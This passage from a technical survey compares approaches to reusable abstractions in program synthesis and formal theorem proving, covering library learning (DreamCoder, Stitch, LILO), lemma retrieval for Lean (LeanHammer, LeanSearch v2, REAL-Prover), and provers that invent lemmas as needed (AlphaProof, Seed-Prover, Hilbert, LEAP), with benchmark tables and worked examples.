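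The objective therefore rewards functions that would have helped with past tasks, in the hope that future tasks will be similar. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) criticises DreamCoder and its successors for assuming a fixed set of programs, and studies learners who must form abstractions without knowing which tasks will come next. The library also depends on which solutions the search finds. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) avoids this by searching directly for a library in which every task has some solution, instead of solving the tasks first and compressing the solutions.

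### What DreamCoder achieved

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. In text editing, they trained it on 128 automatically generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% after, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The competition's best entrant, CVC4, solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. With the same resources, DreamCoder solved 84.3%, even though it used a single learned library for all the problems and the competition supplied hand-made primitives for each one.

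The improvement from 3.7% to 79.6% combines the effects of the library and the recognition model. To separate them, the researchers ran versions without the abstraction phase, versions without the dreaming phase, and versions that stored whole solutions as new functions without compressing them. The full system solved the most test problems in every domain. The gap was widest in drawing pictures and building block towers, where it solved nearly all the problems and no alternative solved more than 60%. This is good evidence that compressed functions were more useful than saved solutions, at least for a system that searches by enumeration. Runs with deeper libraries also solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.79), but this is weaker evidence because the libraries deepened over the same cycles in which the recognition model improved.

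Two further experiments began with much more generic primitives. In the first, DreamCoder received numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and basic list functions such as `map`. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities and had built functions for adding vectors and taking their inner product, as well as a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. In the second, DreamCoder began with a few primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a basic means of recursion. It solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented standard functions such as `map` and `fold`. This took about five days on 64 processors.

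### Faster compression

The abstraction phase was too slow for long programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with Stitch, which builds candidate functions directly instead of rewriting every program. Stitch starts with an unfinished pattern and fills its gaps one at a time. In the example above, the pattern `take ? ?` matches all three programs, and the matching parts contain 17 symbols. Filling a gap can't add matches, so no function that begins this way can save more than 17 symbols. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more than a pattern's limit, it drops that pattern and everything that could grow from it.

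Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method on DreamCoder's own benchmarks and usually compressed at least as well. On eight collections of 250 longer programs, Stitch learned libraries of up to ten functions from 80% of each collection and shrank the remaining programs by factors of about 2.6 to 11.6. Its average running time was at most 77 seconds, while DreamCoder's method ran for hours with 256 gigabytes of memory without finding a single function. Stitch on its own cannot discover functions like `map` that take other functions as inputs, but running it after a few rounds of rewriting recovers many of them.

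Stitch compares programs as they are written, so it does not detect that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add one to a number. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that also accepts equations, such as x + y = y + x, and looks for shared structure among all the equivalent forms. Its main example has three drawings of polygons with 208 symbols in total. A learned function for a polygon of any size reduces this to 72, including the function's definition. Removing the original programs' pointless instructions to scale a shape by 1 leaves 196 symbols, but a method that compares programs as written then gets no lower than 81, because the unscaled shapes no longer match the scaled ones. With the rule that scaling by 1 changes nothing, babble gets back to 72. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), which applies similar methods to numerical functions, notes that Stitch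 guarantees the quality of what it finds but cannot use such equations.

### Language as a guide

People's descriptions of a task often name the concepts that would help solve it. Wong and colleagues built LAPS, an extension of DreamCoder that uses these descriptions by learning which words go with which functions. If many descriptions contain "gon", as in "a large six gon", LAPS favours a library with a function that matches the word. On a set of drawing tasks harder than DreamCoder's original set, LAPS raised the average share solved from 43% to 82%. Part of this gain came from better libraries. When the researchers removed all language and used plain enumeration, the best LAPS library solved 62% of the tasks, the best DreamCoder library solved 41%, and the original primitives solved none.

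LILO also uses a language model, OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, to propose programs from a task description and some solved examples. A DreamCoder-style search looks for further solutions, Stitch compresses them, and another language model gives each new function a name and a short description. Codex could write some programs that enumeration would rarely find. It could list the five vowels, which a blind search would have to find among 26⁵ combinations of letters. Stitch made "vowel" a function, and LILO could then define a consonant as a letter that is not a vowel.

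To compare the finished libraries on their own, Grand and colleagues ran the same timed search with each one, without using any language. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved.

| Library | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original primitives | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| DreamCoder's library | 41.6 | 91.6 | 30.6 |
| LILO's library | 64.3 | 92.6 | 41.1 |

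For this kind of search, a learned library makes an enormous difference. The results are quite different when the language model takes part:

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, library without names | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, library with names | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
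| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Functions with names like `fn_42` made the language model worse in all three domains. Adding names and descriptions recovered some of the loss in text editing and scenes, but the model still did no better than without a library. Comparing the last two rows gives the fairest estimate of what the library adds to the complete system, since both include the language model and the search. The difference is half a point or less in two domains. It is 11 points in drawing, but LILO's three runs there varied so much (a standard deviation of 22 points) that this could easily be chance.

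The model without a library still learned from its earlier work, because its prompt contained examples of tasks it had solved. Grand and colleagues suggest this is a kind of library learning without compression. They doubt it would scale to large libraries, since models can overlook information in a long prompt.

### Libraries for coding agents

Recent work has moved from small artificial languages to ordinary software, where AI agents write so much code that duplication has become a problem. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces Librarian, which samples several ways to merge separate programs into a shared library and keeps the best. It compressed code 1.6 to 2 times better than coding agents did, and its results were more often correct. Librarian keeps DreamCoder's objective but measures a program's length by how improbable it is under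 a language model.

In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a series of related applications while maintaining one library for all of them. Each series consisted of eight websites or four reproductions of AI research papers. Code that does the same job can look very different in two applications, so their system first describes each block of code in plain language and then compares the descriptions. The applications worked about as well as ones that agents had built separately, and the websites had significantly less code and duplication. A simpler version, in which the agent looked for shared code without these descriptions, tended to concentrate complexity in a few functions. On the websites, Librarian achieved the shortest description length but made this concentration worse, so compression alone is an imperfect guide to good design.

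The most direct test of whether models can design useful libraries is *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model designed a library from a list of required capabilities, such as those of a tool for reading command-line options. Three less capable models then used the library to write programs. The researchers repeated this for 15 libraries and 242 programming problems, and compared the programs with expert solutions. A program scored 100 for simplicity if it was no larger or more complex than the expert's.

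| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| Established, written by people | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| Designed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |

Libraries made the programs simpler but raised the cost of writing them, and had almost no effect on whether the programs worked. The researchers included only problems that were solvable without a library, so this result does not refute the claim that a library extends what a system can solve. The results also show that some current models can write libraries about as useful to other models as the ones people have written, although the libraries from DeepSeek V4 Pro led to a lower overall score than no library at all.

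In 11 of the 15 tasks, the models reproduced the main abstractions of the established library. They had no internet access, so they had probably learned those designs in training. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to design specifically for AI users and to test its drafts on other agents, its libraries shared fewer names with the established ones (13.4% instead of 19.4%) and its score rose slightly, from 44.1 to 46.4.

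Library learning is also used in theorem proving, where systems such as LEGO-Prover and DreamProver store lemmas instead of functions. *VeriBase* (2026) combines functions and lemmas for software verification, on the grounds that a reusable function is of limited help in a proof without reusable theorems about what it does.

### How much people build in

Critics can object that these systems discover less than they appear to, because people choose the domains, the primitives and the tasks. In most of its experiments, DreamCoder began with functions suited to the domain, such as a pen for drawing, and a neural network suited to the type of data. The tasks may also already contain the concepts. Cao and colleagues suspect that the pointless scaling by 1 in their polygon programs is left over from a generator in which people had already defined a "scaled polygon". If so, the system recovered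 an idea that people had put into the data. Language can supply concepts in the same way. The best LAPS run solved 98% of the drawing tasks with descriptions from templates, but only 59% when people wrote the descriptions for both training and testing.

This objection has a good partial answer. The original primitives solved under 1% of LILO's drawing tasks, so they alone do not explain its results, and the physics and Lisp experiments show that DreamCoder can build useful concepts from very general ones. But people still chose the physical laws and the programming exercises, and DreamCoder found concepts that people already had. None of these experiments shows a system inventing an abstraction that was new to experts and using it to solve a problem they could not.

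Ellis and colleagues say that learning so much from so little, as DreamCoder does, is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they cite the year of processor time it needed to rediscover a few standard functions. They would rather start with rich resources that people have already built, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages, and have the system learn specialised concepts on top. In theorem proving, that would mean starting from mathlib and learning what it lacks.

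## The case for one large shared library and good search in it

Supporters of a large shared library think people have already found most of the abstractions a prover needs. Mathematicians spent centuries working out good definitions and general lemmas, and mathlib's contributors have rewritten many of them in compatible form. On this view, a prover gains most from a broad, curated library and a reliable way to find the right entry in it. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeanSearch v2* that a prover without good search has to prove its own versions of existing lemmas for each problem, which wastes computation and makes the proofs harder.

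One of their examples is the theorem that, for every prime p, the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible, meaning that it is not a product of two polynomials of lower degree with whole-number coefficients. The classical proof makes a substitution and applies Eisenstein's criterion. In Lean it is quicker to cite three lemmas from distant parts of mathlib. The first rewrites the fraction as 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹, the second shows that this sum is a cyclotomic polynomial, and the third states that all cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible. Cyclotomic polynomials do not appear in the problem, so a prover must work out that they are relevant before it can search for lemmas about them.

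### Why a bigger library can make search harder

Without good search, adding lemmas to a library can make proofs harder to find. In the earlier example of a 12-step theorem, one lemma cut the main proof to 7 steps with 11 possible moves at each, or about 2 × 10⁷ sequences. Suppose the library also contains 1,000 irrelevant lemmas and the prover considers all of them at every step. It then has 1,011 moves at each step and about 10²¹ sequences, a billion times more than the 10¹² it would face with no library.

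Suppose a selector offers only 8 lemmas at each step, with the needed one among them. Together with the 10 basic moves, that gives the prover 18 moves at each step and 18⁷ sequences, or about 6 × 10⁸. The search is about 30 times larger than with the single perfect lemma, but still about 1,600 times smaller than with no library. If the selector leaves out the needed lemma, the search is larger than with no library, because the prover needs all 12 steps with 18 moves at each, or about 10¹⁵ sequences.

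Researchers met this difficulty long before language models. In explanation-based learning, a program solves a problem, works out why the solution worked and stores the explanation as a general rule. In the late 1980s Steven Minton found that such a program could become slower as it learned more rules, because it had to check at every step whether each rule applied. He called this the utility problem. A rule is worth keeping only if, over all the times it applies, it saves more time than the program spends checking it.

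Minton's program deleted rules that failed this test. Premise selection lets a prover keep them. A lemma that helps with one problem in 100,000 barely slows the search on the other 99,999, as long as the selector rarely selects it for them. The value of a very large library therefore depends on how good the selector is.

### From shared symbols to neural retrieval

The first widely used selectors compared symbols. MePo, which Jia Meng and Lawrence Paulson published in 2009 for the proof assistant Isabelle, starts from the symbols in the goal and picks facts that share enough of them. It can then add the symbols in those facts and repeat the search. It needs no training, but it has trouble finding lemmas whose symbols differ from the goal's, such as the one about cyclotomic polynomials. MaSh (2013), also for Isabelle, uses classical machine learning to rank a lemma higher if existing proofs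 of similar goals used it.

Neural selectors match lemmas to goals more loosely, by meaning. A neural network called the encoder turns the text of each goal or lemma into a vector, a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers. The selector then ranks lemmas by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the goal's. ReProver (2023) gives the lemmas it finds this way to a language model that writes the next tactic in Lean. Magnushammer (2024) reorders its first results with a second model and passes them directly to Isabelle's automated tactics.

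### Training a retriever

Finished proofs provide the training data, because each one records which lemmas helped with which goal. In contrastive training, the encoder learns to place a goal close to a lemma from its proof and far from other lemmas. For one goal and one correct lemma, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ) ) ]

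Here s⁺ is the similarity between the goal and the correct lemma (at most 1), s₁ to sₙ are its similarities to n wrong lemmas, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.05, the correct lemma has similarity 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Almost all of this loss comes from the wrong lemma at 0.5, whose term is about 400 times as large as the term for the one at 0.2. The encoder therefore learns very little from wrong lemmas it already places far from the goal.

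Trainers therefore look for hard negatives, wrong lemmas that resemble right ones. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REAL-Prover*, first trained an encoder with ordinary negatives. They then used it to rank the lemmas for each goal and drew a hard negative at random from ranks 30 to 100. Lemmas in the top 30 might well be usable even if the recorded proof did not use them, so treating them as wrong could teach the encoder a mistake. In the second round, the loss was zero once the correct lemma was closer to the goal than the hard negative by a fixed margin.

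The usual measure of a selector is recall at k, the share of the lemmas in the recorded proof that appear among the selector's first k suggestions. If a proof uses four lemmas and three of them are in the first 16, recall at 16 is 75%. Suggested lemmas that would support only a different proof do not count toward recall.

### LeanHammer

A hammer is a tool that fills small gaps in a formal proof automatically. It selects facts that may help prove the goal and translates them, along with the goal, into the language of an external automatic prover. If that prover succeeds, the hammer rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant so that the kernel can check it. The first hammer was Isabelle's Sledgehammer, from 2006. Zhu, Clune and colleagues built the first general one for Lean, described in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025).

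Zhu and colleagues trained their selector, LeanPremise, on about 470,000 goals from 206,000 mathlib proofs, which gave 5.8 million goal-lemma pairs. ReProver's training data included only lemmas that the next tactic named. Zhu and colleagues wanted the lemmas that would finish the proof, so they also collected those that automated tactics had used without the proof naming them. They removed 479 basic facts of logic, which the selector would otherwise have recommended constantly. Each training step used 256 correct pairs and three random wrong lemmas for each pair. Since many lemmas suit several goals, the loss for each goal ignored any other correct lemmas in the batch. The largest encoder has only 82 million parameters, and selection takes about a second.

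The rest of LeanHammer consists of existing tools. Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches for proofs by applying rules, can use the selected lemmas as rules. It can also send a goal and the lemmas to the automatic prover Zipperposition. If Zipperposition finds a proof, Duper, a less powerful prover inside Lean, proves the goal again using only the lemmas in that proof.

In one example, the goal is to prove that y and the greatest common divisor of x and y divide each other exactly when y divides x. LeanPremise suggests 32 lemmas, and Aesop splits the goal into its two directions. For the first direction, Zipperposition receives the top 16 lemmas and uses only the 1st and 6th. It fails on the second direction, but Aesop applies the 18th lemma, which leaves two easier goals. Zipperposition and Duper prove one of these, and the 4th lemma closes the other.

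Zhu and colleagues tested LeanHammer with different selectors on 500 mathlib theorems excluded from LeanPremise's training. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of theorems LeanHammer proved, the first when only Zipperposition received the lemmas and the second when Aesop also tried them as moves.

| Selector | Recall at 32 | Zipperposition only | Aesop too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
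| ReProver | 38.7 | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| MePo | 42.1 | 21.5 | 26.3 |
| LeanPremise | 72.7 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Lemmas from the human proof | 100 | 37.8 | 41.0 |

ReProver's row clearly shows the utility problem. Its suggestions helped Zipperposition, which can ignore lemmas it doesn't need, but when Aesop tried them as moves, LeanHammer proved fewer theorems than with no suggestions. MePo's recall was only slightly higher than ReProver's, so recall alone does not explain this. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ReProver, which its developers designed to help a language model write the next tactic.

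LeanPremise nearly doubled the number of theorems proved. Zhu and colleagues raised the share proved to 33.3% by trying four configurations of LeanHammer in turn, and to 37.6% by adding the theorems proved with MePo. MePo, which dates from 2009, evidently still finds useful lemmas that the neural LeanPremise misses. On six projects outside mathlib, LeanPremise raised the average share of theorems proved from 14.9% to 20.7%.

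LeanHammer failed on 59% of the theorems even when given the lemmas from the human proof (last row of the table), which limits what better selection could achieve here. When Zhu and colleagues used Zipperposition without Aesop, the main causes of failure were that Zipperposition couldn't find a proof from the right lemmas (44% of theorems) and that the translation failed (22%). Nearly all the theorems LeanHammer did prove have human proofs of one or two lines. For longer proofs, a prover needs a plan as well as the right lemmas.

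### LeanSearch v2

LeanPremise looks for lemmas whose vectors are close to that of the current goal, but the most similar lemma may not be the one that works. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of proving that n times the sum of the squares of n real numbers is at least the square of their sum. Similarity search returns the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which requires nonnegative numbers, but the numbers in the goal may be negative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for all real numbers and proves the result.

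LeanSearch v2 tries to find lemmas for a whole proof instead of a single goal. Its standard mode searches mathlib using questions in ordinary language. To build it, Gao and colleagues had a language model describe every entry in words, starting with the most basic entries so that later descriptions could draw on earlier ones. An encoder finds the 50 descriptions closest to a query, and a second model reorders them. Neither model was specially trained on mathlib. In a test with 810 queries, the right entry was among the first ten results 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the specially trained search engine of *Lean Finder* (2025).

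In reasoning mode, a language model takes a theorem and writes a proof sketch (an outline whose intermediate claims are still to be proved) and a search query for each step. Standard mode runs the queries, and another model discards the irrelevant results, even if none remain. The first model then judges whether mathlib can support the whole sketch. If it can't, the model revises the sketch based on the steps that failed and searches again, up to three times. This costs about $1.10 per theorem.

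Experts took 69 substantial theorems from recent additions to mathlib and listed the key lemmas in their proofs, treating interchangeable lemmas as one. Reasoning mode found 46% of these lemmas within its first ten results, compared with 38% for the best general-purpose retriever and only 9% for the best premise selector. Gao and colleagues attribute the selectors' poor results to their being designed to help with the current goal rather than the whole theorem. Reasoning mode's first ten results included a complete set of key lemmas for 30% of the theorems.

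To see whether better retrieval leads to more proofs, Gao and colleagues gave the search results to a simple prover. A language model writes a proof, receives Lean's error messages and tries again, for up to eight rounds. They tested the prover on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, and on 50 of the recent mathlib theorems. The table shows how many it solved.

| Problems and language model | No retrieval | Standard mode | Reasoning mode |
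|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H (100), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| FATE-H (100), Kimi K2 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Recent mathlib theorems (50), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Reasoning mode also gives the prover its sketch, so standard mode better isolates the effect of retrieval. With another retriever in the same experiment, the prover solved 16 of the FATE-H problems without a sketch, so the retrieved lemmas probably account for most of the gain. The results for the recent theorems show a difference in the same direction, but three problems in 50 could be chance.

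Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from retrieval than the weaker Kimi K2, solving 10 extra problems in standard mode compared with 7. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models needed less help from a library. But both models did so badly without retrieval that the comparison is weak evidence of how much retrieval would help a prover that already solves most of the problems.

### REAL-Prover

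REAL-Prover builds a proof one tactic at a time and retrieves lemmas for the current goal at each step. Shen and colleagues trained two versions of its 7-billion-parameter language model on the same data, one with retrieved lemmas in its input and one without. This comparison is fairer than removing retrieval from a model that was trained with it.

On FATE-M, a set of 141 undergraduate algebra problems, retrieval raised the share solved from 44.7% to 56.7%, a gain of 17 problems. On ProofNet, whose 186 test problems come from textbooks in several subjects, the share rose only from 22.6% to 23.7%, a gain of two problems. The FATE-M problems all rely on definitions and lemmas that mathlib already contains, which may explain part of the difference.

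Retrieval can also shorten proofs that the model would find anyway. A p-group is a group in which every element has order a power of the prime p. One problem is to prove that if a homomorphism maps a p-group onto another group, the second group is also a p-group. Mathlib contains this fact, and with retrieval REAL-Prover cites it in one line. Without retrieval, the model unfolds the definition and proves it in six steps.

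### Does a model that has read mathlib still need to search it?

Retrieval improved REAL-Prover's results even though its training data included about 92,000 proof steps from mathlib. This is evidence against the idea that a language model trained on mathlib can recall the lemmas it needs without search.

*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also tests search, using problems from category theory, the study of very general structures. Proofs about category theory in Lean depend heavily on mathlib's definitions. Given up to four rounds to write and correct each proof, Gemini 3 Pro solved 12 of 100 problems without search and 20 with it. The paper's more prominent claim is that the system with search doubles the best ordinary result from 12% to 24%, but this compares two different language models and gives one of them extra rounds of correction. The researchers found that failed attempts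 often cited lemmas that do not exist, sometimes because the model had guessed a name or used one from another version of mathlib.

Search matters less in other tests. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) added features one by one to a simple prover based on Claude Opus 4.5 and measured the effect on 100 Putnam problems. Letting the model correct its proofs with Lean's error messages helped most, followed by letting it keep notes on past attempts. Search tools helped least, and they included web search as well as library search, so library search alone may have helped even less.

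With a larger budget, the same prover solved 66% of FATE-H and 59% of the LeanCat problems. With their best retrieval, Gao and colleagues reached 20% on FATE-H, and Xu and colleagues reached 24% on LeanCat. A stronger model with notes and up to 50 rounds of correction evidently made a much larger difference than switching retrievers. The prover also had search tools, so its scores don't show that search is unnecessary.

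Competition problems may also be a poor test of library search. Shen and colleagues note that problems like those in miniF2F often need few of mathlib's theorems. *Lean Finder* reports "modest but consistent improvements" on miniF2F and ProofNet from adding retrieval to provers that write a whole proof at once.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPS*, found a less consistent pattern on miniF2F. They gave two small provers a list of lemmas from one of seven selectors and counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Their own selector, DAPS, raised one prover's score from 49.9% to 54.0% and the other's from 48.2% to 49.1%. With several other selectors, the second prover scored lower than it did with no list. Its best score came with LeanPremise, the selector that gave the first prover its worst score. Neither prover was trained to use such a list, so Chen and colleagues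 expect larger gains from provers that are.

Search thus seems to help substantially in algebra and category theory, where a proof may depend on one specialised entry, but only a little on most competition problems. The language models in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reproduce more of mathlib without search.

### What a model cannot remember

Even a model that had memorized all of mathlib would miss later changes, and a project may depend on lemmas outside mathlib. A search index is much easier to update than a model. When someone calls LeanHammer, it sends its server any definitions and lemmas that are new to the server, which computes vectors for them without retraining the encoder. The same method would work for lemmas from a prover's own earlier proofs. Gao and colleagues computed vectors for all of mathlib in about six hours on a single processor.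 Retraining a selector also takes little compute by the standards of language models, and *Reap* (2026) rebuilt the training data from a recent version of mathlib, with 897,414 goal–lemma pairs.

This reply is persuasive in principle, but there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect. Gao and colleagues chose theorems that entered mathlib more than six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends, so the model could not have memorised their proofs, but the lemmas those proofs need may be much older. A proper test would compare theorems that depend on new lemmas with similar theorems that depend on old ones.

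Selectors are also weakest on rarely used lemmas, which a model is least likely to remember. Chen and colleagues tested selectors on theorems from files that the selectors had not seen in training. LeanPremise included a needed lemma in its first 32 suggestions 89% of the time when the lemma was among the most frequently used, but 39% of the time when it was among the rarest. DAPS, which also uses a lemma's place in mathlib's dependency graph, raised the figure for the rarest lemmas to 50%. A strong model probably knows the common lemmas already, so average recall overstates a selector's usefulness to such a model.

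A model may also fail to use an up-to-date library when it has one. Requena and colleagues told every model which versions of Lean and mathlib to use and gave it search tools. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash still tried to import files that did not exist, often ones from older versions. Such imports were the first error in 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts and 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's, compared with about 1% or less for two Claude models.

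Gao and colleagues concede that a strong agent can make up for a weak retriever by rephrasing its queries many times, or do without one by proving the lemmas it needs itself. They still see a use for retrieval, because a proof that relies on existing results is shorter and fits better into the library. This benefit gives mathlib's maintainers a reason to want good search, but it doesn't help a prover prove more theorems.

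## The case for strong models that invent lemmas as they need them

A prover that can't find a lemma in mathlib can try to prove it, and supporters of the third view expect strong models to do this routinely. They think experience from past problems belongs in a model's weights, where it makes good proof steps more likely. They also think the key lemmas for a hard problem are usually specific to that problem, so saving lemmas from a system's earlier work would add little. They would still keep mathlib, which their own provers use.

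### Learning from checked proofs

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known prover that stores what it learns in its weights. A Gemini model first translated around a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the statements by searching over possible proof steps. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to suggest such steps again. The improved model could solve harder problems, which gave it more proofs to learn from.

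A stored lemma makes a search shallower, while training makes it narrower. In the earlier 12-step example, the strong model considered only two moves at each step.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), including one that only five of the 609 school-age contestants solved. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and trained on its proofs of them until it could solve the original. For a claim about all whole numbers, for example, a variation might cover only the primes. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems.

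The proved variations do not become lemmas that AlphaProof can cite. The model may produce similar steps more readily, but it has to write them out again each time. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, this training starts from the general model and uses only the problem and its variations. If training for the next problem also starts from the general model, AlphaProof loses what it learned about the last one, unless the developers add the new proofs to its general training data.

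Harmonic's prover Aristotle combines this kind of training with a list of lemmas. After a failed attempt, it keeps the lemmas it has proved, proposes new ones and retrains its model on records of the search. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the retrained model solved problems that the original could not solve with the same search budget, although that budget does not seem to include the retraining. Retraining was particularly useful for new definitions with few lemmas about them. The model learned to chain basic steps, which partly made up for the missing lemmas.

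A model may also absorb parts of mathlib. ByteDance trained its Seed-Prover 1.5 by reinforcement learning and let it search mathlib at any point. During training, the prover came to solve more problems with fewer searches. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) interprets this as the model internalising what it had found in earlier searches. But the model may just have learned to waste fewer calls, since its use of all tools fell from about 15 calls per attempt to 10, and fewer than three of those were searches. The experiment also used a single version of mathlib, so the model never encountered a renamed lemma.

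Training can also make a prover try too narrow a range of proofs. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model, on miniF2F. The model proved 42 theorems with 32 attempts at each and no more with 64, because it kept trying similar proofs. A collection of proved lemmas at least gives each new attempt a different starting point.

### Thousands of conjectures about one problem

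The first version of Seed-Prover writes a proof as separate lemmas followed by the main theorem. If the main proof fails, the next attempt can still use the lemmas that Lean accepted. *Seed-Prover* (2025) calls the system's three settings light, medium and heavy.

Seed-Prover's light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and the model's own summaries. It solved a problem from the 2022 IMO with at most 256 generated proofs, whereas Seed-Prover needed 8,192 without revision. The medium setting also applies the light process to difficult lemmas that the main attempts failed to prove. It raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 201 to 331 out of 657, but used far more computation.

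In its heavy setting, Seed-Prover starts without a plan and has a model propose about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem concerns an unknown function, the model might conjecture that the function is periodic or always increasing. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, adds the proved ones to a lemma pool for that problem, and uses them to propose more conjectures. After several days, the pool holds several thousand lemmas.

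Seed-Prover then ranks the lemmas by how rarely its attempts to prove them succeeded, how relevant a language model rates them, and how long their proofs are. It uses a few hundred of the top-ranked lemmas in a final attempt with the medium setting. ByteDance's researchers found that lemmas with a low success rate were often crucial to the final proof.

At the 2025 IMO, ByteDance's systems solved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. Three of the five needed the heavy setting, which uses so much more computation that these successes do not show how much the pool itself contributed.

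### Splitting a proof sketch

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) combines a general-purpose language model with a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. The smaller model first makes four attempts at the theorem. If they fail, the general model searches mathlib, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean proof sketch. The sketch uses the keyword `sorry` in place of each missing proof, so Lean can check that the intermediate claims would imply the theorem before they are proved.

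The smaller model then makes four attempts at each claim. If these fail, the general model judges whether the claim is true. If it judges the claim false, Hilbert writes a new sketch. If the claim seems true, the general model attempts a short proof, and if that fails, Hilbert writes a separate sketch to split the claim. It can repeat this splitting to a depth of five.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems and 99.2% of miniF2F's 244 test problems. On miniF2F, the score rose from 75% without splitting to 98.4% with two levels of splitting. This gain exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the version without it was the smaller model alone with four attempts per problem. With 8,192 attempts, the smaller model reached 92.2% by itself.

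Results depended heavily on the general model. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker gpt-oss-120b, the number of PutnamBench problems solved fell from 462 to 88. The weaker model had solved 86 of 644 on its own with a simpler method of correcting its proofs. Splitting a problem into lemmas evidently helps only if the model can choose useful claims and write working sketches.

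Removing mathlib search had a much smaller effect. Hilbert solved only three fewer miniF2F problems, but its average number of calls to the general model rose from 548 to 862 on problems that needed splitting. The third view predicts this, since the library reduced the computation needed for proofs but barely changed which problems Hilbert could solve. But miniF2F problems need little of mathlib, so the result might not hold in more specialised subjects.

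### Sharing lemmas in a graph

Hilbert may work on closely related claims several times in different branches. To avoid this, *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the sketches and lemmas for a theorem in one graph. A goal can have several alternative sketches, and proving all the lemmas in any one of them proves the goal. If two sketches use the same lemma, LEAP has to prove it only once.

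One of their problems concerns an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, where c₀ is not 0. The task is to prove that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k different real roots. LEAP defines K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chooses a k that is at least 2 and greater than K. Its sketch assumes that the polynomial has at least k real roots and uses four lemmas to reach a contradiction. The diagram shows the resulting graph, plus a hypothetical Sketch 2.

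```
Goal: for some k, there are fewer than k real roots
  Main sketch: needs A, B, C and D
    A: k or more real roots means exactly k roots and degree k
    B: exactly k roots, degree k and k ≥ 2 together mean k ≤ K
         Sketch 1 (products):    needs P1, P2, P3 and S1, S2, S3, S4
         or
         Sketch 2 (reciprocals): needs R1, R2, R3 and S1, S2, S3, S4
    C: the chosen k is at least 2
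    D: the chosen k is greater than K
```

Lemmas A, B and C together give k ≤ K, which contradicts D. Lemma B is the hard one. For each root, Sketch 1 multiplies cₖ by all the other roots. The squares of the k resulting numbers add up to K. For example, x² − 3x + 2 has the roots 1 and 2, so the numbers are 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 5, and K is 9 − 4 = 5. The product of the k numbers is a nonzero integer, so the product of their squares is at least 1. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, k nonnegative numbers whose product is at least 1 have a sum of at least k, so K is at least k.

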